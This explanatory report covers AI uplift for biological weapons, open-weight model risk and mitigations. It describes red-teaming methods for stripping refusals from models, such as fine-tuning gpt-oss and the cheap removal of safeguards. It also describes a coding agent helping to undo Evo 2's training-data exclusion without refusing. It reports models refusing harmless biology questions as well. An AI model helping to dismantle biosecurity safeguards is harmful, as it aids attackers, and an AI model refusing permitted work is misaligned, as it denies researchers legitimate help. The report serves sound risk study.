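Anthropic has run several planning trials with its own models. In one from 2025, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). One group had basic internet access, and another also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans. Zhang and colleagues write that trials of this kind found notable uplift, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4. As of July 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed no such trials by DeepSeek, Meta or Z.ai (listed as Zhipu), which all publish their models' weights.

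People using later models made fewer serious mistakes but still made some. In a 2026 virology trial, people using Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for people using Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's results.

Anthropic then tested Claude Mythos 5 by having five teams use it to plan a catastrophic biological attack. Each team consisted of a biologist with a doctorate, an operations expert and a skilled AI user. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, with the least for acquiring materials and for production. Every plan had critical gaps. The teams rated the help themselves, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with teams that had no model.

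Another of Anthropic's exercises suggests that Mythos 5 can sometimes make up for missing expertise. Six biologists, each working with an AI expert, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Only three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three pairs without a specialist did better than every pair with one. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. But six pairs are too few to show that specialists have lost their advantage, and nobody tested the designs in a laboratory or a field.

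Gupta and colleagues, most of them from Amazon, ran a much larger planning trial with people who had far less training. They tested an unreleased model with 527 non-experts, including 139 in the biology part. Each participant played a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. Some worked with only the web, some had the model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model and then used the model to revise it. Experts scored every plan four to six times without knowing whether the model had contributed.

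The model produced no "material" uplift in biology, where its effect was the smallest of the four kinds of weapon studied. By the lowest of the experts' averages, biological plans written with the model's help had a 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties. But Gupta and colleagues set a high standard for material uplift. An improvement had to be statistically significant and cover at least a tenth of the scale, for both new and revised plans. A model that was useful only for starting a plan would not have met this standard. The model did meet it for radiological weapons, and Amazon then retrained it.

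The results from Anthropic and Amazon may differ because the models had different abilities. The participants also differed greatly. Anthropic's teams included biologists with doctorates and people who were skilled at using AI, while Amazon excluded anyone who had finished a biology degree.

### The argument about tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* compares laboratory biology to plumbing and surgery, which people learn by watching someone experienced and by failing many times. On this view, AI makes instructions easier to find, but the main obstacle has always been a lack of practical skill.

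Written instructions also don't fit every laboratory. Water, equipment and materials vary from place to place, so somebody has to adapt a procedure before it will work, according to the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs. A group at the University of Cambridge argues that AI may help people design a weapon but can't remove the need to test it repeatedly in the physical world. These arguments fit the experience of Anthropic's teams, whom the model helped least with the physical stages.

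Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that the term lumps together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. With other scientists at SecureBio, they give these estimates:

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Following a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
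| Adapting a procedure to new conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

They accept that expert judgement is a barrier, but they think many people could learn basic laboratory skills. They point out that about 7,500 students, some still at school, enter an international engineering biology competition each year. But most of those students have teachers and proper laboratories, which a lone attacker may not have.

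Active Site's trial partly supports both sides. More than half of the people without AI learned to keep cells alive within eight weeks, a higher rate than the researchers had expected, even though this takes practical skill and nobody taught them. But so many people struggled to measure liquids that on the second day the researchers lowered the standard for moving on to the next tasks. Only about 6% of all participants completed the core tasks.

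The disagreement depends mainly on which skills an attacker needs. Jia and colleagues say that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills. If they are right, a patient novice might need little more than time and good advice, and AI can supply the advice. If an attacker instead needs judgement that takes years to develop, a model that explains procedures well won't be enough. Outsiders can't easily check Jia and colleagues' claim, because a public demonstration would have to describe the route.

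People also disagree about whether models already have tacit knowledge. In an interview summarised in *AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work*, Richard Moulange argues that the Virology Capabilities Test measures this knowledge because its questions cover problems that virologists learn to solve through experience. He has a point, since models evidently know much that people once had to learn from a supervisor. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also cites research that found current models could accurately guide someone through making a live virus from DNA. But in a written test, someone has already noticed the problem and described it clearly, which a beginner may be unable to do.

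The newest models still struggle with some kinds of expert judgement. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records behind 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked them to choose the next step. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, but each met only about 41% of the criteria. The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge.

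A trained biologist could give such a hint but a novice usually couldn't, which is one reason to expect AI to help people with some training more than complete beginners. Anthropic's testers found that Mythos 5's procedures stayed superficial until an expert refined them, and that the model often continued with a flawed request even after detecting the flaw. But expertise doesn't remove every obstacle. According to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that scientists use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

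Helping a trained person could also add more risk than helping a novice. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI doubles everyone's chance of success. A trained person whose chance rises from 10% to 20% gains 10 percentage points. A novice whose chance rises from 0.1% to 0.2% gains 0.1 points, so it would take 100 such novices to add as much risk as one trained person. There are far more novices than trained virologists, but only a tiny share of either group would want to attempt an attack.

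### What nobody has tested

No public trial appears to have measured how much AI helps experienced biologists with laboratory work. That is a serious gap if they gain the most from AI. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends that researchers start testing designs for such trials now, because they will be much harder to run than trials with novices. One difficulty is that experts can already do many simple tasks, so a useful trial would need harder ones, which may take longer and come closer to dangerous work.

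There also appears to be no published laboratory trial of novices using late-2026 models. Recent tests have mostly measured the models alone. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026), for example, introduced 100 tasks that test how well AI agents interpret data from everyday experiments. Such tests are quicker and cheaper than watching people work for eight weeks, but the 2025 results show that a model's test scores can be a poor guide to what a novice will achieve. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, urged the company to expand its tests with people.

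Even Active Site's trial covered only part of what an attacker would have to do. Its participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to buy materials or avoid attention, and did the tasks separately instead of using the product of one in the next. This made the trial easier than a real attack, but other conditions made it harder. Participants worked alone for four hours a day, couldn't study the subject at home and weren't allowed to ask anyone for help. A determined group could take longer than eight weeks, divide the work and recruit someone who already had laboratory skills. No one has tested how much a model would help such a group.

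It is also unclear how a given amount of uplift would change the chance of an attack. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged a human-caused outbreak to be twice as likely if a future version of the trial found that AI made success five times as likely. This is an informed guess, and many of them had expected far more people to finish the first trial than actually did.

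GovAI's article recommends running a new trial every six months and says the main obstacle is a shortage of skilled staff, not money. Speed matters particularly for open models. Active Site finished its trial in August 2025, and the results came out in February 2026. If open models trail closed ones by four to six months, some were already about as capable as the models in the trial by then. The article also advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, which matters most for open models because nobody can recall them after a worrying result.

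## What do tests of open models show about biological risk?

Open-weight models contain a lot of biological knowledge, and at least one leading open model answers sensitive biology questions more readily than closed American models. But there is little public evidence on how much the best open models of late 2026 could help someone make a biological weapon. The most detailed study, from OpenAI in August 2025, examined an open model that newer ones have since surpassed. Specialised models trained on DNA and proteins are a separate concern because many are free to download and few have safeguards, but for now they mainly help people who already know biology.

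### OpenAI's worst-case study

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. Developers of open models had usually reported how often a model refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that refusal rates describe only the released version, which an attacker can alter.

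OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could train an existing model further but couldn't build one like gpt-oss. They then played that attacker, using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to train the larger of the two gpt-oss models to stop refusing requests, search the web as it worked and solve biology problems. They gave it extra practice at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, its weakest skill. OpenAI never released this version.

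OpenAI ran four biology tests, and SecureBio ran four more.

| Compared with | How the strengthened gpt-oss did |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 (closed) | One point better on one of OpenAI's tests and worse on the rest, but about level on average on SecureBio's |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 (open) with web browsing | About 3 to 5 points better on average on SecureBio's tests |
| Human experts | Better at long written answers, worse at finding mistakes in procedures |

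When the researchers ran the model many times on each question and took the most common answer, its scores stayed about the same. This suggests that an attacker can't make up for missing biological knowledge by retrying, whereas a hacker can sometimes retry a failed exploit until it works.

Wallace and colleagues judged the added risk small for two reasons. One was that the strengthened gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, which OpenAI had rated below "High" in biology. OpenAI rates a model "High" if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the strengthened gpt-oss didn't reach High.

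The other reason was that similar models were already available. On most tests, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking scored at or near the level of the ordinary gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability, and they described the added harm as "limited" in their paper at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

Wallace and colleagues strengthened only their own model before comparing it with other open models, so they probably overstated its lead, which errs on the side of caution. But even the ordinary gpt-oss beat the other open models by a statistically significant margin on TroubleshootingBench, a test that matters more than most and was designed to resemble practical laboratory help. Biologists with doctorates wrote down procedures they had used in the laboratory and that nobody could find online, then asked what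 had gone wrong in an imagined failure. So the release added more on this test, and least where other models already had the knowledge.

Wallace and colleagues may have underestimated the model's absolute ability. They acknowledge that their training data was limited and their harness simple, so a well-equipped attacker might get better results from the model.

### What has changed since August 2025

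The comparison with other open models has the same weakness as any marginal-risk test, because each release raises the baseline for the next. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say developers should also consider absolute risk. The three open models they used are now old, and a developer repeating the comparison today could use Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 as the baseline. It could then call the added risk small even for a model far more capable than gpt-oss.

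The argument from absolute ability was stronger, but developers of the best open models probably can no longer use it to show that their models fall below OpenAI's High level. In July 2025, a few weeks before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI was already treating its closed ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. CAISI has since found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which came out five months after ChatGPT Agent. Unless open models are unusually weak in biology, the best of them have passed the level that OpenAI treats as High. That label is partly a precaution and doesn't prove that a novice could succeed.

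OpenAI's method remains more useful than its conclusion. Strengthening a model's biological abilities before release is a more realistic test of risk than counting how often it refuses requests. But it is expensive and requires biological expertise and good training data, which smaller developers may lack.

### How much biology open models know

The Virology Capabilities Test, on which novices with AI had outscored experts, is one of the three biology tests that AI companies use most, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. SecureBio tries to write the test's 322 questions so that nobody can find the answers online. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* gives the scores from the test's launch in 2025, and SecureBio has since published scores for newer models.

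| Who took the test | When | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists with web search | 2025 | 22.1% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 2025 | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5, before release | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, before release and with biological filters off | Late 2026 | About 61% |

The last score, from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), leaves out questions the model refused.

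All three models in the table are closed. The strengthened gpt-oss matched o3 on average across SecureBio's tests, including this one, so it probably beat most experts. SecureBio publishes a dashboard of biology scores for models from nine companies. But its detailed reports on GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra depended on early access from OpenAI, and no similarly detailed public reports appear to exist for Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 or DeepSeek V4. If open models trail closed ones in biology by the four to eight months typical of other fields, the best of them would score around 50% on the virology test by late 2026, though this estimate is extrapolated from general ability.

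General science tests suggest the gap in knowledge is small. CAISI tested several models on GPQA Diamond, which has difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and on FrontierScience, which has olympiad problems in the same subjects.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | FrontierScience |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 91.4% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | 90.4% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.9% | 79.5% |
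| GPT-5.5 | 95.5% | 79.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 92.9% | 83.0% |

GLM-5.2 scored within five points of every closed model on GPQA Diamond and within nine on FrontierScience. The gap was much wider on ExploitBench, where it scored less than half of Mythos Preview's score. The GPQA Diamond scores are close partly because the test is too easy for all of these models. Still, the results fit the expectation that open developers can keep up more easily in published science than in skills that need a lot of specialised training. Neither GPQA Diamond nor FrontierScience measures whether a model can guide laboratory work, and both cover other sciences as well as biology.

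The most recent evidence is anecdotal. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), the researcher Bede Constantinides describes giving several models a harmless question about why a laboratory technique works and having the molecular biologist Joshua Quick grade their reports. At their highest effort settings, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 85% and GLM-5.3 scored 75%, the same as Claude Opus 5. At a lower setting, the three open models scored between 60% and 75%. DeepSeek's 85% answer cost five cents, compared with $2.15 for Claude's.

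One question and one grader are too few to rank the models. But the question was fairly demanding, because little research on the technique has been published and the explanation is counterintuitive. Quick rated every completed report as factually accurate. The models were weakest at judging conflicting studies, which a trained biologist could do without them but a novice probably couldn't.

### Willingness to answer

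CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, which it answered more often and in more detail than the American models in the same test, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI kept the American models' public filters on and ran GLM-5.2 without any, as a person would on their own computer. The comparison reflects what a user would experience, but part of the difference comes from the filters rather than from the models' training.

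GLM-5.2 resisted some attempts to get around its refusals, and well-known tricks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI treats these results as a lower limit on how easily people could misuse the model, because anyone with the weights can remove its refusals entirely.

CAISI's test measured whether models complied with requests and how detailed their answers were, but not whether the answers were accurate. CAISI assessed detail by checking each answer for relevant keywords, so an answer could contain the right words and still be wrong. GLM-5.2's result shows that its safeguards are weaker in practice than those of the American models, but it doesn't show that GLM-5.2 gives better help to someone planning an attack.

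Other research has found that a model's willingness to help and its ability to do so are separate. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) audited 32 language models, using software to judge whether the protein sequences they produced might be harmful. The models' refusal rates didn't predict how hazardous the output looked. Their ability to produce biologically plausible sequences mattered more. A willing model may therefore produce nonsense, and a model that usually refuses may be dangerous when it complies. The hazard ratings were computer predictions, so the audit doesn't show that any of the sequences would work.

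Refusals can also hinder legitimate work. In Constantinides's comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 refused the harmless question on biosecurity grounds. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a benchmark of 542 prompts that tests whether models refuse hazardous questions and answer acceptable ones. On 29 October 2026, Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the acceptable questions. A week later it answered 56.7%, while still refusing almost all the hazardous ones. Anthropic could make that correction because it controls the service, but until then a biologist with an ordinary question might have had good reason to use an open model.

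Developers of closed models can also fix safeguards that are too weak. Before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio tested an early version with its outer biological filters switched off. The model refused only 2.1% of requests in one high-risk test. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused them all. Testing before release is even more important for an open model, because copies of the first version stay in use.

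### Missing tests

There is much less public evidence about the newest open models' abilities in biology than in hacking. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 that covered only hacking, and there appears to be no equivalent government assessment for biology. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier in general ability, not biology specifically. For GLM-5.3, the small comparison by Constantinides and Quick seems to be the only public result specific to biology. Governments and companies may be keeping other results private because a detailed account of a model's abilities could help an attacker.

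The American company Reflection published its own safety results for Beam, its first open model, which it released in October 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has a section on biological weapons and also reports that, on average across all the kinds of harm Reflection tested, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. Like CAISI's test, these averages measure how often a model complies or refuses, so they don't show how much biological help Beam could give if someone removed its refusals.

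Better test scores would measure only part of the risk. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, the biosecurity researcher Turner (2026) examines how far such scores are from an estimate of actual danger. A model's score on the virology test doesn't measure how many people would try to misuse the model, whether they could get materials or whether they could do the work. The novices in Active Site's trial, for example, had models that did well on written tests, but they still rarely finished the laboratory work.

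### Models trained on biological data

Biological AI models are trained on data such as DNA or protein sequences. Unlike a chatbot, they usually produce a sequence, a predicted shape or a score, with no explanation. For example, AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein, and Evo 2 has learned patterns in the genomes of many organisms. Researchers use such models to study disease and design drugs. *Biological AI models* (2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, draws on a dataset of 480 such models.

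Academic groups build and publish many of these models. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes RFdiffusion3, a protein-design tool that the University of Washington released as open-source software in December 2025. The tool runs about ten times faster than its predecessor.

Small groups can match the best biological AI models more easily than the best language models. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, April 2026) describes how three MIT graduate students took four months to build Boltz-1, an open model that matches AlphaFold 3's accuracy. The paper estimates that training AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million at 2021 prices and might cost as little as $50,000 today. Arcee's Trinity, one of the cheapest large language models trained from scratch, cost $20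 million.

Only 3% of 375 surveyed biological AI tools, about 11, have any safeguards. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026) takes this often-repeated figure from the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues. On its own, the figure is a poor measure of danger, because many of the tools may have no obvious harmful use. More informatively, the same report finds that 23% of the highest-performing tools have high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those are fully open source. Together, these figures imply that about one in seven of the highest-performing tools is fully open source and has high potential for misuse.

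Developers also rarely run biosecurity tests before releasing biological models. Righetti and colleagues cite an Epoch AI finding that developers did so for fewer than 2.5% of the models they released. The developers of Evo 2 and ESM3 were among the exceptions.

These models are hard for beginners to use. A user has to choose a suitable tool, prepare the data, run the software and decide which of its suggestions are worth testing. SecureBio's test of whether AI agents could use biological models divided a single protein-design project into nine tasks. A design that scores well on a computer may also fail in practice, and only laboratory work can show whether it does.

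Expert scientists have used biological models to design a substantially modified virus that infects bacteria, not people. This shows that such models can help design a working genome, at least when experts use them.

### How coding agents lower the barrier

Righetti and colleagues argue that coding agents are blurring the division between the risks from language models and those from biological models. People concerned about biological risk used to treat these as separate problems, expecting language models to help novices obtain existing knowledge and biological models to help experts design something new. A coding agent can write the code that runs a biological model, so its user needs less programming skill. It can also help an expert try many more designs, or help people alter existing biological models and build new ones.

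SecureBio's tests support part of this argument. SecureBio asked a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them. It scored between 77.9% and 106.6%, in some cases beating the published baseline. GPT-6.2 Astra is a closed model, and the tests measured how well it could reproduce existing tools, not whether it could invent a dangerous one. Even so, lack of skill is becoming less of an obstacle to building these tools.

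Coding agents also threaten one of the few safeguards biological models have, which is leaving dangerous data out of training. Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. They hoped this would make the published model of little use for designing dangerous human viruses.

In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) used a set of tests called BioRiskEval. They found that leaving data out of a model's training may not be enough protection, because the model can sometimes regain the missing knowledge. But they also found that Evo 2's relevant abilities were modest, and concluded that people couldn't readily exploit them for harm.

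Righetti and colleagues then tested whether someone without biological training could undo part of this safeguard. One of them, Kamile Lukosiute, had worked as an AI engineer but had no background in biology. Using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, she spent a weekend and about $760 to largely reproduce a result that had taken an expert several weeks. Claude Code did most of the difficult work and never refused.

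The comparison makes the agent look somewhat more capable than it was, because Lukosiute could use helpful research that hadn't been available to the expert, and her engineering experience mattered when the agent made mistakes. The altered Evo 2 model improved at predicting the kind of material it had trained on, but its improvement on new examples wasn't statistically significant. Righetti and colleagues also think the altered model poses little risk, because other public models already do better at the relevant tasks. Their experiment is better evidence that this kind of safeguard is fragile than that Evo 2 is dangerous.

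Anthropic could in principle detect and block this kind of work in Claude Code, which is a closed service, but not if the user ran an open model instead. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro can carry out long programming jobs, so an open agent could probably do much of what Claude Code did, though nobody appears to have published such a test. Open language models may therefore matter for biological risk partly because they can operate other open models privately.

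A shortage of data may limit how far this goes. Scientists spent decades and about $12 billion gathering the protein structures used to train AlphaFold 2, while Righetti and colleagues think the training itself cost about $1 million. Even an agent that writes excellent code can't learn from experiments nobody has done. Righetti and colleagues think data is probably a strong bottleneck but aren't sure, because some narrow tasks may need relatively little of it. NTI also expects gaps in the data to leave open models further behind proprietary ones.

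### Novices and trained users

The evidence suggests that open language models can now supply novices with much of the information that worried developers of closed models in 2025 and early 2026. *BioTIER* (2026) describes evidence that closed models could plausibly help people with basic technical backgrounds pursue known biological weapons. That evidence led developers such as Anthropic to add special protections. Open models of similar ability probably pose the same risk without those protections. But the evidence doesn't show that a novice with an open model could carry out the laboratory work. Biological AI models probably add little for novices, who don't need a new design to attempt a known threat and would struggle to tell a good design from a bad one.

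AI models could help trained people more than novices, because trained people can check a language model's advice, fill in what it leaves out and choose among a biological model's suggestions. SecureBio's virologists found that GPT-5.5 tended to withhold practical details while giving high-level direction. They thought this would make it less useful to novices but might still benefit experienced attackers. Someone using an open model with its refusals removed could ask for the practical details too.

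Even for experts, a better design is only part of the work. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* finds that AI helps a lot with information and substantially with design, but that its effect on a complete biological attack is low and uncertain. According to NTI, the gap between what AI can do on a computer and what people can carry out in a laboratory is still a major constraint. That gap is much smaller for a group that already has a laboratory and experienced staff. Such groups are rare, but they are the ones a capable open model is most likely to help.

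## What would reduce the risk, and at what cost to openness?

The most dependable protections are outside the model. Faster software updates and screening of orders for synthetic DNA hinder attackers whatever model they use, and neither restricts open models. Changes to the model can make biological misuse harder, but no published method stops an expert for long. Delaying a release gives defenders some time, and withholding the weights gives them more but takes away most of what people value in open models. The European Union, the United States and China still allow companies to publish the weights of very capable models, though the EU attaches conditions.

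### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Training a model to refuse leaves its knowledge in place, so anyone who removes the refusals can use that knowledge. A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the training text, so the model never learns it.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. The filtered models scored much lower on tests of the dangerous subjects and no lower on unrelated tests. To simulate an attack, the researchers then trained the models further on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models remained substantially resistant to this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by earlier methods.

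That is a large improvement, but those 10,000 steps probably cost only about $200 in computing. Many people are also willing to alter models. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) counts about 7,000 models on the hosting site Hugging Face that people have fine-tuned specifically to lack safeguards.

Undoing a safeguard also gets cheaper as chips and training methods improve. If the cost falls by a factor of g each year, a safeguard that should still cost B to undo after t years has to cost this much today:

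B × gᵗ

Epoch AI has estimated that each year, better methods cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold, and hardware provides about 1.4 times more computing for the same money. Together these make g about 4.2. A safeguard would need to cost about $740,000 to undo now to keep out a lone attacker with $10,000 for three years. If only hardware improved, about $27,000 would be enough.

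A bigger model should cost more to alter, because each training step takes more computing, and GLM-5.3 has over 100 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. But larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, so they may recover missing knowledge in fewer steps. There appear to be no published measurements of how resistance to tampering changes with size.

O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it, for example through a search tool. Filtering therefore works best for knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere. It also makes the model less useful to biologists who study those threats. One answer might be to keep two versions. According to *Five Things* (2026), Anthropic and the company AE Studio have built an "off switch" for dual-use knowledge, which has both peaceful and harmful uses. If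 the switch really removes the knowledge instead of hiding it, a developer could publish the reduced version and offer the full one to vetted scientists.

Filtering is much less promising for hacking, because hacking is hard to separate from ordinary programming. Finding flaws is also hard to separate from exploiting them. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, but the model improved most at exploiting them, according to the company's page for *GLM-5.3*. Moonshot tried to reduce the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the model still matched Claude Mythos 5 in British tests. Successfully reducing a model's hacking ability would also make it less useful to people who look for flaws in order to fix them.

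### Training a model to resist alteration

Developers can also try to make a finished model hard to change. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) simulated attempts to restore dangerous knowledge during training and adjusted the model to resist them. A model with 8 billion parameters protected this way withstood hundreds of steps of further training. But Qi and colleagues (2024) re-examined this method and a similar one in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that small changes to the test could make the protection look far weaker.

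A safeguard in a published model can't be repaired after release, so it has to withstand attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Such safeguards may still be worth using, since they stop casual misuse and barely affect honest users. But they aren't strong enough to justify publishing a model that would otherwise be too dangerous.

### Testing a strengthened version first

Before publishing a model, a developer can find out what a skilled attacker might turn it into, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This matters because further training can make a public model much more capable. GLM-5.3, for example, is GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public, with about a month of extra training. According to Z.ai's figures, collected by the German site KIberblick in *GLM-5.3*, the number of ExploitGym tasks completed rose from 29 to 105 with a two-hour limit and from 39 to 130 with a six-hour limit. Tests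 of GLM-5.2 as released would have missed most of that potential.

Such a test still gives only a lower limit on what an attacker could do with the model, because attackers may later have better methods. The test is expensive, and the developer has to keep the strengthened version from being stolen. It also reduces the risk only if a bad result can stop the release.

### What two weeks can achieve

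Z.ai strengthened GLM-5.3's safeguards and gave selected security partners access to the model in the two weeks before it published the weights on 28 August 2026. It also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). Axios reported that Z.ai said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity.

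*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified delaying the release of a model's weights on safety grounds. That makes the delay a useful precedent, but two weeks is short for most of the work a delay is meant to allow.

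| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Z.ai's delay | 14 days |
| CAISI's published assessment of GLM-5.3 | 34 days after the announcement |
| Active Site's laboratory trial with novices | 8 weeks, plus about six months to publish |
| Japan's published results for GLM-5.3 | 77 days after the announcement |
| Usual time a software maker gets to fix a privately reported flaw | 90 days |

The American and Japanese results came out after anyone could download the model, so they couldn't have informed the decision to release it. In two weeks, a developer can run hacking benchmarks and a well-staffed company can fix a few urgent flaws, but a study of whether the model helps people do laboratory work takes longer.

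The extra safety training seems to have achieved little, since Anthropic and Irregular both found the model's safeguards weak. Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public. The delay probably helped mainly by giving defenders time.

Z.ai's delay added only a little to the head start that defenders already had. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its partners on 7 April, 143 days before GLM-5.3's weights came out, and Z.ai's delay accounts for only the last 14 of those days. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of the machines still vulnerable to a flaw get the fix every 30 days. About 28% would have it after 14 days and 96% after 143. Many real machines never get a fix, and no delay is long enough to protect those. But the example suggests that months of early access can protect far more machines than two weeks can.

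### Longer delays and withheld weights

OpenAI and Anthropic use a more lasting restriction. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that both companies require organisations to register before using the models best at security exploits. The companies can extend access as defences improve and withdraw it if someone abuses it.

The drawback of restricting access is that the developer chooses who gets protected first. Large software companies are sensible choices because one fix can protect millions of people, but a small security team or a volunteer maintainer may be left out. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, but warns against making such restrictions permanent. It also notes that finding a flaw doesn't fix it, and that the people who write and distribute fixes already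 struggle to keep up with reports.

Early access and openness are compatible if the developer sets a date for publishing the weights. A delay of about 90 days would match the usual time for fixing a reported flaw. But the developer would lose some of its advantage over competitors, and the delay would achieve little if another company published an equally capable model in the meantime.

Withholding the weights altogether has the same problem. If the United States had stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo, an attacker could have downloaded Moonshot's more capable Kimi K3.1 Pro instead. Withholding would slow attackers considerably only if nearly all the leading open developers did it. They are few enough that an agreement is conceivable, but they compete with one another and are based in rival countries.

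### Protection that works against any model

An attack succeeds only if every necessary stage succeeds, so a check that stops nine in ten attempts at one of those stages cuts the chance that the whole attack succeeds to a tenth of what it was. This is true whether the attacker used GLM-5.3, a closed model or a textbook. The benefit is smaller if the attacker can find another route or keep trying.

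Installing updates faster removes flaws that any attacker could use. This matters more now that an open model can turn some public fixes into working exploits. Software makers can help by releasing an update as soon as its fix becomes public and by installing it automatically. But updates can't stop an attacker who uses a stolen password or a flaw that nobody has reported, so organisations also need to limit what one account can reach and watch for unusual behaviour. Basic measures reduce the risk but don't remove it. Kimi K3.1 Pro had successes against a simulated company with antivirus software.

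Governments could pay for much of this work without restricting any model. The Stimson Center criticises the Trump administration for proposing to cut $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget while devoting more attention to controlling AI models.

DNA screening does a similar job in biology. Scientists often order custom DNA from companies. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with a database of dangerous ones and, if a sequence looks suspicious, checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. This provides a chance to intervene at a physical stage of an attack, after someone has used an AI model for advice.

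Wittmann and colleagues (2025) found that screening software missed many AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins. They worked with its developers on an update, which caught about 97% of the versions most likely to function. The study was done entirely on computers, so nobody confirmed which designs would have worked. Still, it shows that developers can repair screening software after finding a weakness, an advantage it has over safeguards in published weights.

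Screening DNA orders fails if an attacker can find a company that doesn't do it, and in much of the world it has been voluntary. Laboratories can also make some DNA on desktop machines, so the makers of those machines would need to build in checks too. Screening doesn't stop an attacker from using material they already have. Still, it inconveniences few honest customers, and it would be useful even without AI.

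Hosting and computing companies could provide a third kind of check. A site such as Hugging Face can remove models that people have altered for misuse, and a company that runs open models for customers can screen their requests. Mistral has published Shieldstral, a small model for screening requests, according to The Next Web. Companies that rent out chips can verify their customers' identities.

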